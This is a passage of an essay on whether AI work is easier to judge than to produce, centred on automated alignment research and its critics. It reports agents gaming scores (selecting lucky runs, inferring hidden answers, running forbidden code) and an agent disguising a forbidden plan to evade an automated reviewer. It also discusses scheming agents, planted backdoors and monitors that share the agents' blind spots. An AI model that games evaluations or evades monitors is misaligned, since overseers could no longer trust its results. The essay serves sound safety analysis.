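People who call software easy to check can overlook the 40 hours per task spent building the check. Once it is built, a developer can run it on thousands of attempts with little effort. For a job that the user needs done only once, writing a thorough test and rubric may take longer than writing the code. The rubric also requires someone or something to judge whether a patch follows a project's conventions, and tests were supposed to avoid the need for such judgments.

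### More work to review

When AI makes work easier to produce but not easier to check, unchecked work piles up. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, looked for this in data from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more changes, and the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91%. This is what one would expect if review had become the bottleneck, but the data can't show that AI caused the delay, since the teams that adopted it most may have differed in other ways.

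Scientists describe something similar. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These findings rest on scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily a problem if the best ones get tested first.

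None of this contradicts the second assumption. Reviewing a patch can take a tenth of the time needed to write it and still become the bottleneck if an agent writes a hundred patches a day. The 2018 design was meant to deal with this by training a reward model on a few human judgments and having it make the rest, which works only if a model can judge such work well.

### Do models judge better than they produce?

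Yuda Song and colleagues measured this directly in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They had a model answer questions, had the same model judge its answers, and compared the accuracy of the answers it kept with the accuracy of them all:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of kept answers} - \text{accuracy of all answers}$$

If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the model keeps 50, of which 40 are correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, a gap of 20 points. A model that judged no better than chance would have a gap of zero.

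The size of the gap depended on the task. On mathematics problems, models could improve their results by filtering them, and a relative version of the gap grew steadily with the amount of training computation. On factual questions there was hardly any gap, because judging an answer requires the same knowledge as giving one. A model that doesn't know which year a treaty was signed can't recognize the right year either. Most models also had no gap on Sudoku, even though a person can check a finished grid in a minute. Only the largest models could apply the rules reliably enough to benefit.

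Other researchers found less of an advantage. In *Self-[In]Correct* (2024), Dongwei Jiang and colleagues had models choose among several of their own answers. The models were not reliably better at picking the best answer than at producing a good one. Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones are much better, particularly at checking mathematics, as DeepSeek's verifier suggests.

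A judge's accuracy also depends on which model's work it is judging. *Variation in Verification* (2025), by Yefan Zhou and colleagues, tested 15 models as judges on 12 benchmarks. Judges recognized correct answers more reliably when the problems were easy. They also caught errors by weak models more often than errors by strong models, whose wrong answers tended to be more coherent. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problem.

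A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform with a new agent, because the new agent's mistakes may be harder to detect. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are correct and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If half of a stronger agent's answers are also correct, but its mistakes are subtle enough for the judge to accept 40% of them, only 69% of the accepted answers are correct. In practice the stronger agent will also make fewer mistakes, which may or may not make up for the judge's lower accuracy. A developer can find out only by testing the judge on the new agent's errors, and that requires another way to tell which answers are wrong. Lean provides one for formal proofs, and good tests often provide one for software.

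## Judging alignment research, which has no clear test

No program can confirm that a new training method will keep a future AI system honest, the way Lean can confirm that a proof is valid. Leike nevertheless based a larger plan on the second assumption. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposed building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does most of the research on making AI systems behave as intended. People would then mainly evaluate its work, which Leike expected to be much easier than doing the research themselves.

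Alignment research is a hard test of the assumption because its results can't be checked against known answers, and Leike acknowledged that researchers largely disagree about which conceptual work counts as progress. Mistakes could also have serious consequences, since the research would influence how developers build the next generation of AI systems. But the automated researcher needs to be good at only a few things, and people can discard any result they can't rigorously evaluate.

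### What agreement between reviewers measures

Leike's main evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By Leike's estimate, writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). When two committees reviewed the same papers independently, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because both committees reject most papers. NeurIPS reports that they accepted an average of 22.7% of the 882 papers in its 2021 experiment. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would agree on

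$$0.227^2 + 0.773^2 \approx 65\%$$

of them. The real committees therefore reduced disagreement from an expected 35% to 23%, or by about a third. InstructGPT's labelers did better by this measure. They agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%, so they reduced disagreement by 45%.

One committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195. They disagreed about 203 papers and both accepted only 99, whereas random choices would have given them about 45 in common. The reviewers clearly detected some differences in quality, but *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) concludes that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process.

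Leike also cited 94% agreement on papers rated highly enough for a talk or a "spotlight". This is weaker evidence, because so few papers get those ratings that committees choosing at random would agree almost as often. NeurIPS (2021) calculated that accepting only those papers would have reduced disagreement by just 3% relative to chance.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the reviewers were right. If both committees favored papers with many experiments, they would often agree whether or not the results were true. Leike claimed only that the evidence supports the assumption for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS, and strongly suggests that it also holds for alignment research.

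He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, research by people would be in trouble too, because somebody who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who writes essays about AI risk, points out that people who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good research. But they may not have such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the paper itself.

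Leike recognized that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone can plant hidden behavior in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer unaware of this could read the training code carefully and find nothing wrong. Leike's doubts about judging code that nobody can safely run apply here too.

### Giving alignment research a score

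By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic. *Alignment is not solved* has the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". Its main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and a third grades the result. Claude models improved considerably on these audits between May and November 2025. Leike calls auditing a very imperfect measure but the best one available.

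Leike agrees that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, the kind on which his team had made little progress in 2025. But he doubts that the plan depends on solving such tasks in general, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas, such as auditing production models and using automated attacks to test safeguards against untrusted models. Agents that lack *research taste*, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones several times. He adds that decisions requiring taste take up only a small part of his team's research time.

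In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, tested this approach in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, the strong model learned to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, as a reward model does.

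The agents tried to increase the *performance gap recovered*,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

where $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $c$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $s$ is its accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. If these are 60%, 80% and 65%, the PGR is 0.25.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so new datasets provide a better test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human result on code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading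 methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no significant improvement.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They selected lucky training runs, inferred hidden answers from changes in their scores, and ran code that the strong model was supposed to judge without running it. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but when they patched the environment, the agents found other tricks.

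Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. This is direct, if informal, support for the second assumption from experts judging work in their own field. But they expect ideas to become harder to verify if training rewards only results.

### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed methods for retraining a small open model. Their score was based on how much of the gap to a perfect result they closed on three to five benchmarks:

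$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

In an earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues show that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). These methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

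For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic reports in a summary that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of all the human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

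A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in a few it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

The check for damage to the models' general abilities had a less obvious problem. An appendix by Chen and colleagues shows that instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten passed the check because its test sets were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

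The researchers also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a small example of what Leike's plan needs, which is for one model to help align a more capable one. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, which covered only the ten chosen problems.

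Somebody also had to decide which problems to study and whether the benchmarks measured them well. New or rare failures may have no benchmark, and then the agents have nothing to optimize. To reflect part of this limit, Chen and colleagues changed their title from "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" to "Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures".

Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train AI systems to judge work whose quality is harder to measure, but it would be hard to know whether the training had worked. The researchers had correct labels for both mathematics and code, so they could discover that their best method was only half as effective on code, but nobody has such labels for the quality of a research plan.

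### How sound research could lead to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They consider a series of AI agents in which each generation helps people decide whether the next is safe to deploy. The decision depends on an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective).

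The argument starts from Leike's distinction between *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and *fuzzy* tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

Safety assessments involve tasks with no clear test because researchers can't put a powerful AI system in a position to cause serious harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system.

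Training agents on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 of the 100. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers catch only about 9 of the remaining 28. Fewer errors get through (about 19 instead of 26), but nearly all of them are subtle. The outcome is worse if training also makes subtle errors more common, as it may when they help a paper look convincing.

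Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to a model that it is being tested.

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be scheming or not before any tests, that a safe agent passes every test, and that a scheming agent passes each one half the time. If the agent passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming agent would pass them all if it is. The probability is then

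$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}} \approx 9\%$$

More tests of the same kind would hardly lower the risk of error from shared assumptions. Human research has this problem too, but AI agents often share their weights and training data as well. In the August study, for example, the agents and the monitor checking for cheating were all versions of Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

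Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because the first clear sign of a mistaken assessment could be a misaligned system causing a catastrophe.

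Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do these hard fuzzy tasks reliably, and that human approval can't be the training signal. They doubt that recursive reward modeling is enough in its current form. Even after people break an assessment into smaller questions, experts will disagree about some of them. The answers must then be combined, and existing methods don't account for hidden connections between them. Such connections were less of a problem for the fantasy novel in the 2018 paper, where a mistake in the report on spelling wouldn't affect the report on the plot.

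### Replies on behalf of the plan

Leike replies that people need only an AI system about as good at alignment research as they are, and don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They should be able to understand the system's work because it is in their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, that system could too. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are easy to catch, and they don't estimate how often undetected errors would occur.

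Replicating important results, as Leike suggests, protects against luck and would have exposed most of the cheating in the August study. It protects less against a shared assumption, since ten copies of one model could repeat the same flawed test and get the same answer. Replication by different models and by people using different methods would be more informative. Filtering a large number of findings still requires some taste to judge which ones matter.

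Defenders can also point out that the alternative is research by people, who have their own biases and may not have enough time. The relevant comparison is between research done by people and research done by AI that people have reviewed. Bowkis and colleagues think the AI's research could contain more undetected errors, partly because reviewers will be under pressure to approve a lot of work quickly.

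### Empirical, formal and conceptual research

Carlsmith's essay sorts research by how people can evaluate it, which helps locate the disagreement. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number to increase, as in Anthropic's two experiments. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but researchers can test an idea with experiments or check it with formal methods such as mathematical proof. The third kind is *conceptual* research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. This includes identifying dangers that nobody can test yet and deciding on an overall strategy.

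Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because it resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak, and because its experiments run at the speed of computers. Formal methods can also help, but as with Lean, someone still has to decide whether a theorem about honesty captures what people mean by honesty. That is a conceptual question, and people have a much weaker record on those, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest.

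All of them accept that AI can make progress on problems with good measurements, but they disagree about how much other judgment the plan requires and how early it is needed. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level automated researcher mostly takes more empirical work of the current kind. He accepts that the case for trusting such a system would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy judgments occur throughout the work, even in tasks that look clear-cut. For example, an agent that attacks another model to test its safety has to choose which behaviors to look for and decide what an ambiguous response means.

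Experiments could help resolve some of this disagreement. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests using completed research projects. Success would be good evidence that people can get reliable work from an AI system in a field they can't judge unaided. However, string theorists could check the answers in Carlsmith's test, whereas nobody will know for certain whether a new AI system is scheming when it's time to decide whether to release it.
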